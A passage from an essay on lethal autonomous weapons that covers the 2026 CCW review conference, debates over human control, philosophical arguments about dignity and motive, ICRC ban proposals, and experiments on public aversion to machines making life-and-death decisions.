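States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Mirjana Spoljaric, called for a binding agreement, as JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports. The convention's review conference, which opened in Geneva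 on 16 November, had to decide whether to start negotiating one.

Most of the governments taking part wanted to negotiate a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the group seeking a binding protocol, arguing that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiations on a binding agreement or were open to them. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. According to JURIST, the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a few opponents were enough to block a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

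Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how delegates changed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, which a clear majority had backed early in the week. By Thursday evening they had put its main parts in square brackets, which mark words that states have not agreed on. Friday's version used the term "framework protocol", though nobody seemed to know what that meant. At about two on Saturday morning, the wording was to negotiate an "instrument" with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three delegates had removed both, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

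The majority had therefore given up the word "protocol", and with it any promise of a binding text, before it gave up "negotiate". A group of government experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended this as a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States each kept a veto over binding rules.

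### What "human control" might mean

On the last scheduled day of the conference, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that Presidents Trump and Xi had made a separate agreement in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to China's account of the talks, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

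A human can be involved in an attack in several ways. An officer might approve every attack, watch the weapon and be able to call it off, or do no more than launch it. Humans were involved near Chasiv Yar in this last sense, since somebody sent the drones. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but Small Wars Journal notes that it leaves some doubt about what is appropriate, especially when an enemy is jamming radio signals. France's position is stricter and holds that a human must stay in the decision-making loop, according to Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026).

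### Objections that a better machine could answer

If engineers built a weapon that attacked the wrong people less often than the best soldiers do, some of the usual objections would lose their force. Answering others would require further safeguards.

| Objection | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| The weapon attacks civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering | Better recognition and judgement, proved in realistic tests |
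| Its users cannot predict or explain what it will do | Software that stays fixed after launch, and a record of every attack |
| Machines fight too fast for anyone to stop an escalation | Weapons that wait for a human before they widen the fighting |
| Police forces, criminals or terrorists misuse it | Secure controls, and a machine that refuses unlawful orders |

Arkin's ethical governor was an early attempt to deal with the first objection. The objections about speed and spread are harder to answer, because good judgement in a single machine is not enough. Small Wars Journal warns of a battlefield "flash crash", in which automated forces on both sides escalate before anyone can intervene. This could happen even if each machine reacted sensibly to the other. More accurate weapons would also attract more buyers, so better machines might spread faster. Owuamanam (2026) warns in *The machines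 must not choose who dies* that automated force will fall hardest on those least able to build it or resist it. Who is harmed therefore depends on who owns the machines as well as on how they behave.

All these objections depend on facts that could change. Someone who accepts only these objections should be willing to let machines decide once the facts no longer support the objections. Four other arguments are supposed to hold even then.

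### Dignity and the right to be considered

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, asked in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council whether it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill. If it was, he argued, no number of lives saved could justify it. In later work he argued that an autonomous weapon treats people as mere objects, because it releases force according to a program, nobody considers whether a particular person has to die, and that person has no one to appeal to.

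George Orwell described sparing an enemy soldier out of such consideration while fighting in the Spanish Civil War. The man was running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers, and Orwell could no longer see him as a Fascist, only as a fellow human being. The soldier was a lawful target, so a machine that followed the law perfectly could have killed him. A programmer could add a rule against shooting half-dressed soldiers, but Heyns's complaint would remain, because the machine would spare him for matching a description, without anyone having recognised him as a person.

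The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012), in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, connects the idea with due process, the principle that the state must give a person's case proper consideration before it takes away their life or liberty. In outline, the argument is:

1. Killing a person is arbitrary unless somebody has considered whether it is justified in the circumstances.
2. Only a human being can consider this properly, because doing so requires an understanding of what a human life is worth.
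3. When an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a person, no human being has considered whether killing that person is justified.
4. Therefore the killing is arbitrary, even if the person was a lawful target.

An obvious reply is that missiles do not deliberate either. An artillery crew may fire at a trench several miles away and never learn who was in it. If killing people without considering them individually violates their dignity, much of modern warfare already violates it. Asaro can answer that the crew at least chose the trench and could have asked whether the attack was justified. This version of the argument requires a human to consider each attack but not each victim.

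That answer does not work for mines, because nobody decides who will step on one. Al-Monitor quotes Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at the French Institute of International Relations, who calls an anti-personnel mine an autonomous weapon for this reason. But most states have joined a treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, so mines are a poor example of acceptable killing. They do not clearly support Heyns and Asaro either. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) attributes the ban to the mines' indiscriminate effects, and a mine that could reliably tell a soldier from a child would not have that fault.

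The comparison with due process also has limits. The laws of war generally allow a soldier to shoot a sleeping enemy without anyone having to consider whether that particular enemy deserves to die. But under human rights law, police officers may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, which means considering the person in front of them. So Asaro's argument is more convincing against an armed police robot than against Sparrow's aircraft, unless the aircraft is attacking people who have surrendered.

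The second premise may also be false for some possible machines. One reason Heyns gave for it is that machines are not mortal. But Heyns's argument would still let a drone pilot decide, even though a pilot thousands of miles from the battlefield is in no danger. The relevant difference must be that the pilot knows what it means to lose a life. Functionalists and their opponents disagree about whether a machine could know this without ever having felt anything, as they did over the false police tip. If the functionalists are right, a machine could in principle give an enemy soldier the consideration that Asaro asks for.

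### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that a machine's lack of motives is a problem even if it judges as well as a person. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), they start from the requirement in just war theory that a state go to war with the right intention, and suggest that individual combatants should also act for the right reasons. One of their examples is a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group and joins the army when his country fights a just war against them. Another is a sociopath who obeys every rule but does not care about the people he kills. Even if both men attack only lawful targets, many people would think there was something wrong with sending them to fight.

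An autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath. It may respond correctly to a threat, but on this view it does not act for reasons, so it does not kill the enemy *because* the enemy threatens innocent people.

Real soldiers, however, often kill from bad motives, such as revenge, hatred or a wish to impress their comrades. Part of Arkin's case for robots was that anger makes soldiers more likely to mistreat civilians. If a soldier kills a lawful target in a just war, his hatred shows something bad about him, but it does not obviously make the killing wrong. A man who saves a drowning child only for a reward has still done the right thing. The machine also has no hatred, so an army choosing between it and a racist soldier would have some reason to prefer the machine.

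A missile has no motives, and we judge a missile attack by the motives of whoever fired it. We can judge an autonomous weapon's attack partly by the motives of the commander who launched it, but they may not explain why it killed a particular person. Suppose she sends it to defend a town, and it kills a radio operator behind a wall. She had a good reason for launching the weapon, but if his family asks why it killed *him*, she may be able to say only that the software classified him as a threat. If she had fired a missile, her reasons would have covered the choice of target too.

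This is a real difference, but it does not fully support the argument Purves and his co-authors make. It gives a reason to choose a well-motivated soldier over a machine when both would kill the same people, but it does not show that good motives are worth extra civilian deaths. It also applies only to machines that do not act for reasons. If the system described at the end of the previous section held its fire because it recognised that a man was defenceless, the comparison with the sociopath would not apply to it.

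### Evil in itself

Wendell Wallach, an American writer on machine ethics, proposed in *Terminating the Terminator* (2013) that states declare life-and-death decisions by machines *malum in se*, or evil in themselves. The term comes from the just war tradition, which treats some methods, such as rape and poison, as wrong whatever advantage they bring. An army may not poison a town's wells even if doing so would end the war sooner and fewer people would die.

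Wallach's proposal is attractive in practice because it would let states condemn all such weapons in advance, without arguing about each new model. But his reasons do not quite support it. He says that machines cannot tell legitimate targets from others, lack empathy, and cannot weigh civilian deaths against military aims. He also says they cannot be responsible for what they do, which leads back to the responsibility gap. These are mostly claims about what machines cannot do, and a future machine might be able to do some of it, so they do not show that killing by machine is wrong in itself.

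Someone could drop these reasons and say that the wrongness of killing by machine, like that of rape, needs no further explanation. That may satisfy people who already feel this way, but it gives others no reason to agree. The dispute would then depend partly on how many people share the feeling, which experiments have begun to examine.

The ban on blinding lasers supports Wallach better. In 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, although blindness is not usually worse than death and soldiers may lawfully kill one another. So states were willing to ban a way of harming enemies without showing that it would cause more deaths than the alternatives. But a blinded soldier suffers for the rest of his life. Two soldiers who die instantly, one from a human's bullet and one from a machine's, suffer the same amount, so Wallach still has to explain why being killed by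 the machine is worse.

### Someone who takes the decision upon themselves

Another argument holds that killing is so serious that a human being should have to choose to do it and then live with that choice. If nobody does, people die and it weighs on no one's conscience. This concern is different from wanting somebody to blame. Under Champagne and Tonkens's proposal, a general accepts blame in advance for every death the machine causes, but she does not decide that any particular person should die.

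One reply is that armies have long spread this burden. In some firing squads, one rifle held a blank so that each man could believe he had not fired a fatal shot. Bomber crews release bombs on coordinates someone else chose. Insisting on the burden may also be cruel, because many soldiers suffer for years from memories of the people they killed. If a machine could do a necessary job and spare soldiers this suffering, that would seem to count in its favour.

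The firing squad is a weak example, though, because the blank spared only the men with the rifles. A court and an official had already decided that the prisoner should die. The nightmares are evidence for both sides, since they do terrible harm to the soldier but also help to explain the reluctance to kill that Arkin's robots would lack.

A second reply is that whoever launches the weapon makes the decision to kill. This is more plausible for crude weapons than for sophisticated ones. By Kokhanovskyy's account, the people who launched the drones near Chasiv Yar had decided that everything in a certain area should die. That decision was brutal, and perhaps unlawful, since it made no exception for people who were wounded or surrendering, but humans made it and it covered everyone who died. If a drone could tell a cook from a machine-gunner, and a man reaching for his rifle from a man raising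 his hands, its commander would order it to kill only those who had to be killed, and leave it to work out who they were. She would have decided much less, because the machine would be making the choice that a conscientious soldier makes.

This argument, unlike the objection about errors, becomes stronger as machines improve. It best explains why someone might refuse to let even an excellent machine decide. Its weakness is that following the principle can harm other people. If humans insist on making these decisions and make them worse than machines would, they will mistakenly kill people who would otherwise have lived.

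### An invented example: ten deaths or four

Suppose an army has to drive enemy fighters out of a region where 1,000 civilians live. It can send human units or autonomous machines. Either would carry out 100 operations and kill 50 fighters whom the army may lawfully attack. The human units would also wrongly kill ten civilians, and the machines would wrongly kill four. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable figures of this kind for real weapons.)

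Suppose that, before the fighting starts, each civilian has a 1% chance of dying if the army sends human units and a 0.4% chance if it sends machines. Civilians who cared only about surviving would all choose the machines. They could reply to Heyns that they would rather be alive than have a human being consider their deaths. This is the most serious difficulty for the dignity argument, because the argument is supposed to protect the people under attack.

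Someone who holds that machines must never decide to kill has to accept six more civilian deaths. They cannot say that the machines might make more mistakes than expected, because the example rules that out. They would also have to give the same answer if the human units killed 500 civilians and the machines killed four, which few people would find easy to accept.

A more moderate opponent could say that killing by machine is worse without being absolutely forbidden. Let *w* be the extra wrong in each killing by a machine, measured so that one wrongful civilian death counts as 1. If the extra wrong applies only to the four civilians, the machines are still the better choice as long as

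4 + 4*w* < 10, so *w* < 1.5.

But Heyns and Asaro object to machines killing anyone, including lawful targets. The extra wrong then applies to all 54 people the machines kill, and the machines are better only if

4 + 54*w* < 10, so *w* < 1/9.

On this version, even a small extra wrong would favour the human units. If each killing by a machine were an eighth as bad as a wrongful death, the machines' total would be 10.75, against 10 for the soldiers. The opponent would then have to tell the civilians' families that more civilians were allowed to die partly to spare 50 enemy fighters an undignified death.

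A supporter of the machines also has to accept that the four civilians they kill may not be among the ten whom the soldiers would have killed. Perhaps a soldier would have looked at one of the four, as Orwell looked at the man in the trench, and lowered his rifle. That civilian's family would be right to say that she died because the army chose machines, and the supporter could only answer that the same choice saved more people, whom nobody can name. A supporter who thinks that only accuracy matters should also let a machine pass death sentences if it would condemn fewer innocent people than judges do. Anyone unwilling to accept that thinks that something besides accuracy matters.

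The supporter also assumes that the number of operations would stay the same. An army loses no soldiers when it sends machines, so it might use them more often. At four deaths for every 100 operations, the machines would kill as many civilians as the human units if the army carried out 250 operations, and more if it carried out 300. A government that wanted the benefit of greater accuracy would therefore need to limit when it used the machines, as well as check how accurate they were.

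### What the Red Cross would ban

The ICRC does not want to prohibit all autonomous weapons, which it defines to include mines and some systems that shoot down incoming missiles. According to Al-Monitor (2026), ICRC representative Gisel told reporters in August that it was essential to ban unpredictable weapons, whose effects the operators cannot adequately foresee, and anti-personnel weapons, which target human beings directly.

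The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording for the second ban. The ban would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and weapons whose target profile (the pattern the sensors look for) represents a person. The ICRC's main reason is practical. A person's status can change in a moment, for example when a soldier is wounded or raises his hands, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which a weapon aimed at people would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law. It also expects police forces and armed groups to acquire such weapons.

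The ICRC proposes restrictions on other autonomous weapons. Armies could use them only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus used to carry soldiers may be a lawful target in the morning but not by the afternoon, so a weapon should not be left to decide whether to attack it. The ICRC would also limit how long a weapon could operate and over how large an area, keep it away from civilians, and require a human supervisor who could switch it off.

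These proposals mostly address errors and spread, but the ICRC also has moral reasons. It objected that autonomous weapons in effect replace human decisions about life and death with sensors, software and machine processes (ICRC, 2022). Two weeks after the Geneva conference, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the demand for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

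The proposed ban does not follow exactly from the dignity argument, however. Under the ICRC's rules, an autonomous weapon could still attack a tank with a crew of four. No human would have decided that those four people should die at that moment, and the weapon would not have detected them. If dignity requires a human to consider every lethal attack, this attack should be forbidden too. The ICRC's rules make more sense as a way to avoid mistakes, because a tank is much easier to recognise than a surrendering soldier. They may also be acceptable to more governments.

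### The case against new law

Among the governments that oppose a treaty, Russia argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. In an earlier working paper, it also argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States argued in a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks that autonomous functions could make attacks more accurate and help commanders avoid civilian casualties. This is the same argument as in the invented example, and if the numbers there were right, a ban on weapons that target people could lead to more civilian deaths.

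The ICRC replies that civilians have not fared better in today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts, which have brought widespread and indiscriminate devastation. This is a fair reason not to trust forecasts that wars will harm fewer civilians, but it does not show that the technology caused the devastation or that less advanced weapons would have killed fewer people.

Another reason for caution about a total ban, according to an article in Small Wars Journal, is that adversaries might ignore it or find ways round it. The article instead recommends international standards for testing and accountability, and a clear expectation that human judgement will remain part of every decision to kill. An army that respected a ban could be at a disadvantage against one that did not, but the same is true of bans on chemical weapons, which most governments still support even though some have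 broken them.

Existing law may be stricter than its defenders suggest. The ICRC argues in its position paper that current rules already require people to judge whether an attack is lawful, and that people cannot hand this judgement to a machine. A commander would have to be satisfied beforehand that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it was active, would be lawful. The people who launched the drones near Chasiv Yar could hardly have been sure of that if the drones were going to kill everything they detected.

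It is less clear that anyone could enforce these duties. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander is unlikely to face prosecution if a weapon kills people unforeseeably while it is out of contact. The operators of the drone in Zaporizhzhia could truthfully say they had intended to destroy propane tanks. Castellanos-Jankiewicz therefore wants a treaty that places enforceable duties on states that use unpredictable weapons and makes their manufacturers liable for the harm.

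## Experiments on whether people will let machines make life-and-death decisions

Someone who thinks killing by machine is simply wrong, and gives no further reason, relies on other people feeling the same way. Bigman and Gray (2018), psychologists then at the University of North Carolina, tested whether people do in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. They ran nine studies about machines that make decisions on driving, parole, surgery and missile strikes.

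In most of the studies, Bigman and Gray recruited about 240 people from the United States and Canada on Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid them 20 or 30 cents each. Half read a short text in which a human would make a decision, and half read a version in which a machine would make it. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, whether it was appropriate for this decider to make the decision, whether this decider should be the one to make it, and whether it should be forbidden from doing so. Bigman and Gray reversed the third rating and averaged the three into a permissibility score. Each participant read only one version, so nobody directly compared a machine with a person.

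### Driving, parole, surgery and missile strikes

Participants in the first study read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions, and that in a new model of car either a human driver or a computer program would make them. The human driver scored 4.33 on average and the program 2.80.

The second study was about parole. A state committee of experts and community representatives scored 3.42, and CompNet, a government supercomputer, scored 1.80. The text may have lowered CompNet's score by mentioning that parole decisions involve a prisoner's remorse and the emotional testimony of victims.

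Participants might have rated the machines lower only because they expected them to decide badly. In the next four studies, participants were therefore told the decision and its outcome. In Study 3, a car has hit a boy and damaged his spinal cord. An operation could save him from paralysis but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate, and the boy dies. In Study 4, a drone over Baghdad spots a man in a crowded suburb who looks like a known terrorist. Either Colonel Jones or CompNet decides to fire a missile, which fails to kill the man and kills four children on their way to school.

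Study 5 repeated the drone story with about twice as many people and gave half of them a better ending, in which the missile killed the terrorist and slightly injured a few bystanders. In Study 6, Jason's operation succeeded. The last column of the table gives the gap between human and machine in standard deviations, calculated from the published averages and spreads.

| Study | Decision and outcome | Human | Machine | Gap |
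|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Life-and-death driving decisions, no outcome given | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.6 |
| 2 | Parole, no outcome given | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.6 |
| 3 | Risky operation, the child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.8 |
| 4 | Missile strike, four children die | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.2 |
| 5 | Missile strike, good and bad outcomes together | 3.53 | 1.90 | 1.5 |
| 6 | Risky operation, the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.6 |

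The machine scored lower than the human every time. In Study 5 a successful strike raised the average score from 2.37 to 3.08, but the gap between the colonel and the computer did not change significantly.

We can use these scores to compare deciders, but not to work out how many people would ban the machine. The driving program's 2.80 is almost the same as the 2.81 Dr Jones got after Jason died. CompNet's average scores for missile strikes, all below 2, are closer to a refusal.

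A good outcome also doesn't show that the decider was reliable. People who read that Jason recovered could still have thought HealthComp was lucky, so Studies 5 and 6 leave open the possibility that people object to machines because they think machines are unreliable.

### Minds that think and minds that feel

Bigman and Gray's explanation is that people do not believe machines have a complete mind. Research on mind perception, which is about how people see the minds of others, has found that they judge minds along two dimensions. Agency is the ability to think, plan and carry out intentions. Experience is the ability to feel things such as pain, fear or happiness. In Study 4 participants gave CompNet 2.63 out of 5 for agency, against 3.62 for the colonel, and 1.16 for experience, against 3.28. The text had told them that CompNet was "totally lacking in emotional compassion", but when the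 researchers repeated the study without this description, its experience rating was even lower, at 1.08. (The gap in permissibility was still about one standard deviation.)

To find out whether these ratings explained the aversion, the researchers used a mediation analysis. It divides an effect into parts:

total gap = part through agency + part through experience + remaining gap.

In Study 4, people rated the colonel 2.12 points higher than CompNet on experience. Among people who had read about the same decider and rated its agency equally, each extra point of experience went with about 0.41 more points of permissibility. Experience therefore accounts for about 0.87 points (2.12 × 0.41) of the 1.28-point gap in permissibility between the colonel and CompNet. Agency, calculated the same way, accounts for 0.20. The remaining 0.2 or so was not statistically significant.

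So perceived feeling (experience) accounted for about two thirds of the aversion to CompNet's missile strike. For parole, by contrast, agency accounted for 0.78 of a gap of 1.62, and experience for only 0.18. When Jason's operation succeeded, the effect through experience was not significant.

A mediation analysis can't establish that these figures reflect the reasons people had. The researchers decided at random who read about a machine, so we know that reading about one lowered the scores. But they did not assign beliefs about whether CompNet could feel, and someone who disliked its role for another reason, such as a general distrust of computers, might have rated its mind lower as well. Study 5 gives some grounds for this suspicion, since participants credited the deciders with more mind when the strike succeeded (2.89) than when it killed children (2.56), although the decision was the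 same. Another problem is that ratings of CompNet's experience varied little, because most people put it at or near the bottom of the scale. The figure of 0.41 therefore comes mostly from people who had read about the colonel.

Bigman and Gray ran a better test in a further study of 485 people, which varied the mind of the decider in the story. They described Colonel Jones as high or low in agency and high or low in experience. High agency raised his permissibility score from 2.71 to 3.27, and high experience raised it from 2.76 to 3.24. This is good evidence that people want a human decider to be able to feel as well as think. They seem to share some of the intuition behind Véliz's argument that a being without feelings cannot understand moral reasons, although that does not make the intuition true.

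### Three attempts to make machines more acceptable

The last three studies used Jason's operation again to test ways of reducing the aversion. In Study 7, the 100 participants chose who should decide. Only 4 chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr Jones, and 64 chose Dr Jones with advice from HealthComp.

This suggests that people accept a machine's help if a human makes the decision. Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018), in *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?*, tested a weaker form of human control. They asked nearly 300 people whether humans or computers should decide in 18 situations, including criminal sentencing and the choice of advertisements. Telling participants that a human could override the computer had no significant effect on their preferences. The two results are compatible, because a doctor who takes advice still makes the decision, while someone who can override a computer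 may never override it.

In Study 8, participants heard a recording in which HealthComp described itself either as having no emotions, in a flat computer voice, or as able to feel, in an expressive voice. The expressive version got a higher experience rating (1.95 versus 1.14), but its permissibility rating was not significantly higher (2.43 versus 2.29). Bigman and Gray suspect that the emotional machine also struck people as creepy, and that this cancelled out any benefit. The recording may also have been too weak a test, since 1.95 is still far below Dr Jones's experience ratings of about 4.

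The results of Study 9, which was about expertise, depended on how the researchers asked the question. In one version, participants chose between a doctor, Dr Jones, and a machine, HealthComp. When the decisions of both turned out well 75% of the time, 7% chose the machine. When HealthComp's success rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose HealthComp. In the other version, each participant read that doctors on average succeed 75% of the time, then rated only one decider. A higher success rate made no significant difference to the ratings. Overall, HealthComp was rated 2.49 and Dr Jones 2.94. An average doctor was rated slightly higher (2.94) than an expert machine (2.63), but that difference could be due to chance.

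A machine's 95% success rate is probably hard to appreciate when people judge the machine by itself, even if they are told the average for doctors. People who had to choose between the two could see that picking the doctor meant 20 more bad outcomes in every 100 decisions. Most of them overcame their aversion to the machine, but 28% still chose the doctor. They may have objected on principle or not believed the numbers.

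### After people got to know AI

These participants judged stories about strangers, in 2018 or earlier, when few of them had used anything like today's AI. They saw CompNet only as a picture of a supercomputer. Bigman and Gray note that they did not test whether the aversion was specific to moral decisions, and that people might answer differently if their own child were on the operating table.

Kramer and colleagues found some reason to expect the aversion to fade. The more people had heard about computers making a certain kind of decision, the more they tended to prefer computers for it. The researchers then gave participants an article about kidney exchanges, in which patients swap willing donors who do not match them. Participants' preferences about who should run such an exchange moved about half a point towards computers. Surprisingly, this happened even when the article did not say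 that computers were already doing the job or that they did it well, so reading about the possibility may have been enough.

More recent experiments still find the aversion. Other researchers have found it for doctors who withdraw life support, and Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found it for machines that only give advice. In the first of their four studies, 1,008 people in Britain read dilemmas in which killing one person would save several others. In one dilemma, people hiding from enemy soldiers must smother a crying baby or be found. In another, someone can divert poisonous gas from a room with six patients into a room with one soldier. After giving their own opinion, participants read the recommendation of an adviser, either a human expert or an AI system.

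The human and the AI gave the same advice for the same reasons, but people trusted the AI less. They were less willing to rely on it in future, and they blamed others more for following it. Even people who agreed with the AI were less confident that they would agree with it next time than people who had agreed with the human. Myers and Everett suggest that people see good advice from an AI as more likely to be a fluke. This is a doubt about reliability, which a long record of good advice might remove.

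Across their four studies, with 2,604 people in total, Myers and Everett also found that participants expected AI to be utilitarian, meaning that it would recommend whatever does the most good overall. In cases like the crying baby, people trusted both human and AI advisers less if they recommended the killing. Some of the distrust of AI may therefore come from what people expect it to recommend.

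People do not always reject machines' justifications and advice in such dilemmas. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) reports that participants preferred human justifications when little was at stake but preferred those written by language models in personal moral dilemmas, where the models were much more utilitarian than people. In a dissertation on moral advice, Wolff found that AI advice swayed people's decisions about as much as human advice. So people can be influenced by an AI adviser even when they say they do not trust it.

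### A real decision that people could hand over

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, asked 5,639 people to decide for themselves between two donations. One would give $5 to the Against Malaria Foundation for a mosquito net that protects one child. The other would give $7 to Helen Keller International for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Both reduce the risk that young children will die. The first donation was the default if a participant did nothing for 20 seconds. The researchers actually made the resulting donation for one participant in ten.

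Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision and never learn the result. Some could delegate to another participant, and others to an AI they knew nothing about. In the first experiment, with 800 people, mostly students in Karlsruhe, 17% of those offered the AI delegated to it, while 6.75% of those offered another participant delegated to that person. In the second, with broader samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% for the AI and 18.3% for the other participant.

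In the second experiment, half of the participants only imagined the decision. The table shows how many of them delegated, or said they would.

| Possible delegate | Real decision | Imagined decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 29.7% | 25.9% |
| Another participant | 15.9% | 20.7% |

Even when the donation was imaginary, people were more willing to let an AI decide about it than to let a person decide. When the donation was real, the difference widened because they became more willing to delegate the decision to an AI and less willing to delegate it to a person.

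People who delegated also rated themselves 0.76 points less responsible on a five-point scale than people who kept the decision, and a further 0.24 points less if the delegate was an AI. This is a correlation, so delegating may have made people feel less responsible, or people who already felt little responsibility may have been more likely to delegate.

In the first experiment, participants explained their decisions in their own words. Of the 68 people who delegated to the AI, 30 wrote that it would make a better decision, while only 1 of the 27 who delegated to a person gave that reason. The most common reason for choosing a person was to hand over responsibility, which 12 of the 27 mentioned, compared with 13 of the 68 who chose the AI. The AI was a neural network that the researchers had trained on the choices of participants who decided for themselves, so people who expected it to decide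 better were relying on an imitation of other participants.

Hüholt and Szech think that some people convinced themselves of this. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated AI's ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was imaginary. They also credited AI with slightly more feeling when the donation was real. Among participants who could delegate only to a person, the ability rating was 2.47 either way. Participants were randomly assigned to a real or imaginary donation, so the real stakes must have caused the difference. The difference was small, but it suggests that people rate a machine as more capable when they have a use for it.

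### Why people object to machines and then use them

These experiments asked a different question from Bigman and Gray's, which helps explain why the results seem to contradict each other. Bigman and Gray asked onlookers, who had no burden of deciding, whether a machine was fit to decide. Hüholt and Szech asked people facing a decision whether they wanted to hand it over. In their second experiment, 41% of those who found the choice very difficult did so, compared with 17% of those who found it very easy. Hüholt and Szech also mention a 2024 study of layoffs by Freisinger and Schneider, in which the people who would be affected tended to prefer a human decider, while the main reason for handing the decision to an AI was to relieve the burden of responsibility.

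The human alternatives also differed. Bigman and Gray used a doctor, a colonel and a committee of experts, while Hüholt and Szech used an unknown participant who had no special claim to decide. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people may think, "if a human decides, it should be me." Using an AI is easier to justify because it seems like a different way of deciding. People who delegate to it can say that it would choose better, which sounds more respectable than saying they did not want to choose. A machine can therefore help people justify avoiding a decision, whether or not it can bear responsibility itself.

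Most people also kept the decision themselves. In the second experiment, about 72% of those who could have used the AI did not, and many of them may share the aversion that Bigman and Gray found. The donation was also a mild case, since either choice would help children and neither would kill anyone. Hüholt and Szech tried a harsher version, in which participants chose which of two donation vouchers to destroy, and about the same share delegated to the AI. But destroying a voucher is still much less serious than ordering a missile strike.

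Even so, the results raise a problem for plans that depend on a human supervisor. In Study 7, people were happy for HealthComp to advise Dr Jones because Dr Jones would make the decision. If the pain of a decision makes doctors think better of the machine, some will approve whatever it recommends. Hüholt and Szech raise the same worry about human oversight in general. An army that requires an officer to approve every strike would have to make sure the officer still wanted to make the decision.

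### Would people refuse a machine that did better?

Researchers can separate doubts about performance from objections in principle by telling survey respondents that the machine is better and asking again, but some think such questions are loaded. The political scientist Michael Horowitz tested how support for autonomous weapons changed with the circumstances. In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), the political scientist Charli Carpenter objected that his scenarios all favoured the weapons, and that the best guide to public opinion was what people said without prompting. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that a question without context mixes up opinions about autonomy with opinions about weapons, since a pacifist would object to any weapon, autonomous or not. Carpenter's point is a good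 reason not to treat support in a favourable scenario as support for existing weapons, but researchers still have to describe better performance to find out whether an objection would survive it.

Simon Friis and James Riley surveyed 2,357 American adults about automating 940 occupations, and Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* summarises the survey. Participants rated a sample of the occupations twice, first with AI as it was in 2025 and then with AI that did the job better than people and cost less. The share of occupations that the public was willing to automate rose from 30% to 58%. For a small group, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, better performance made no difference. These jobs do not usually involve deciding who lives or dies, but many involve caring for people, which fits the idea that people want someone who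 can feel to do them.

The most relevant evidence on weapons is *Algorithmic Aversion?*, in which Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka tested three worries about "killer robots": that they are prone to accidents, that nobody will be responsible when things go wrong, and that automated killing is undignified. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Unveiling Public Perceptions of "Killer Robots"!*, people at first opposed the weapons, but soon came to favour them when the risk of hitting the wrong target was lower than with human-operated ones. Mentioning command responsibility or the indignity of automated killing had little effect.

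This makes it harder to base a ban on a widely shared belief that killing by machine is wrong in itself. It suggests that many people object to errors that a better machine could avoid, the first kind of problem in the previous section. The weak effect of the other two worries is harder to interpret. People may not care much about dignity, or those who care may already have had it in mind, so a reminder made little difference. The Prague researchers add in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* that such experiments have mostly been done on Americans and have often used a terrorist as the target, which may inflate approval. They have since run a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varies whether the enemy is a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

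Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered an experiment to count the people who would never accept the machine, a minority that an average can also hide. About 1,500 American adults choose between human decisions and an AI system, for either weapons or court judgements. The AI's advantage starts at 1% and rises in steps, if necessary to 100%, until the participant accepts the AI or has refused every offer. In the weapons version, one of the advantages is better protection of civilians. Participants can also give up part of a bonus payment to change a donation to Stop Killer Robots, which shows whether they will pay to act on their opinion.

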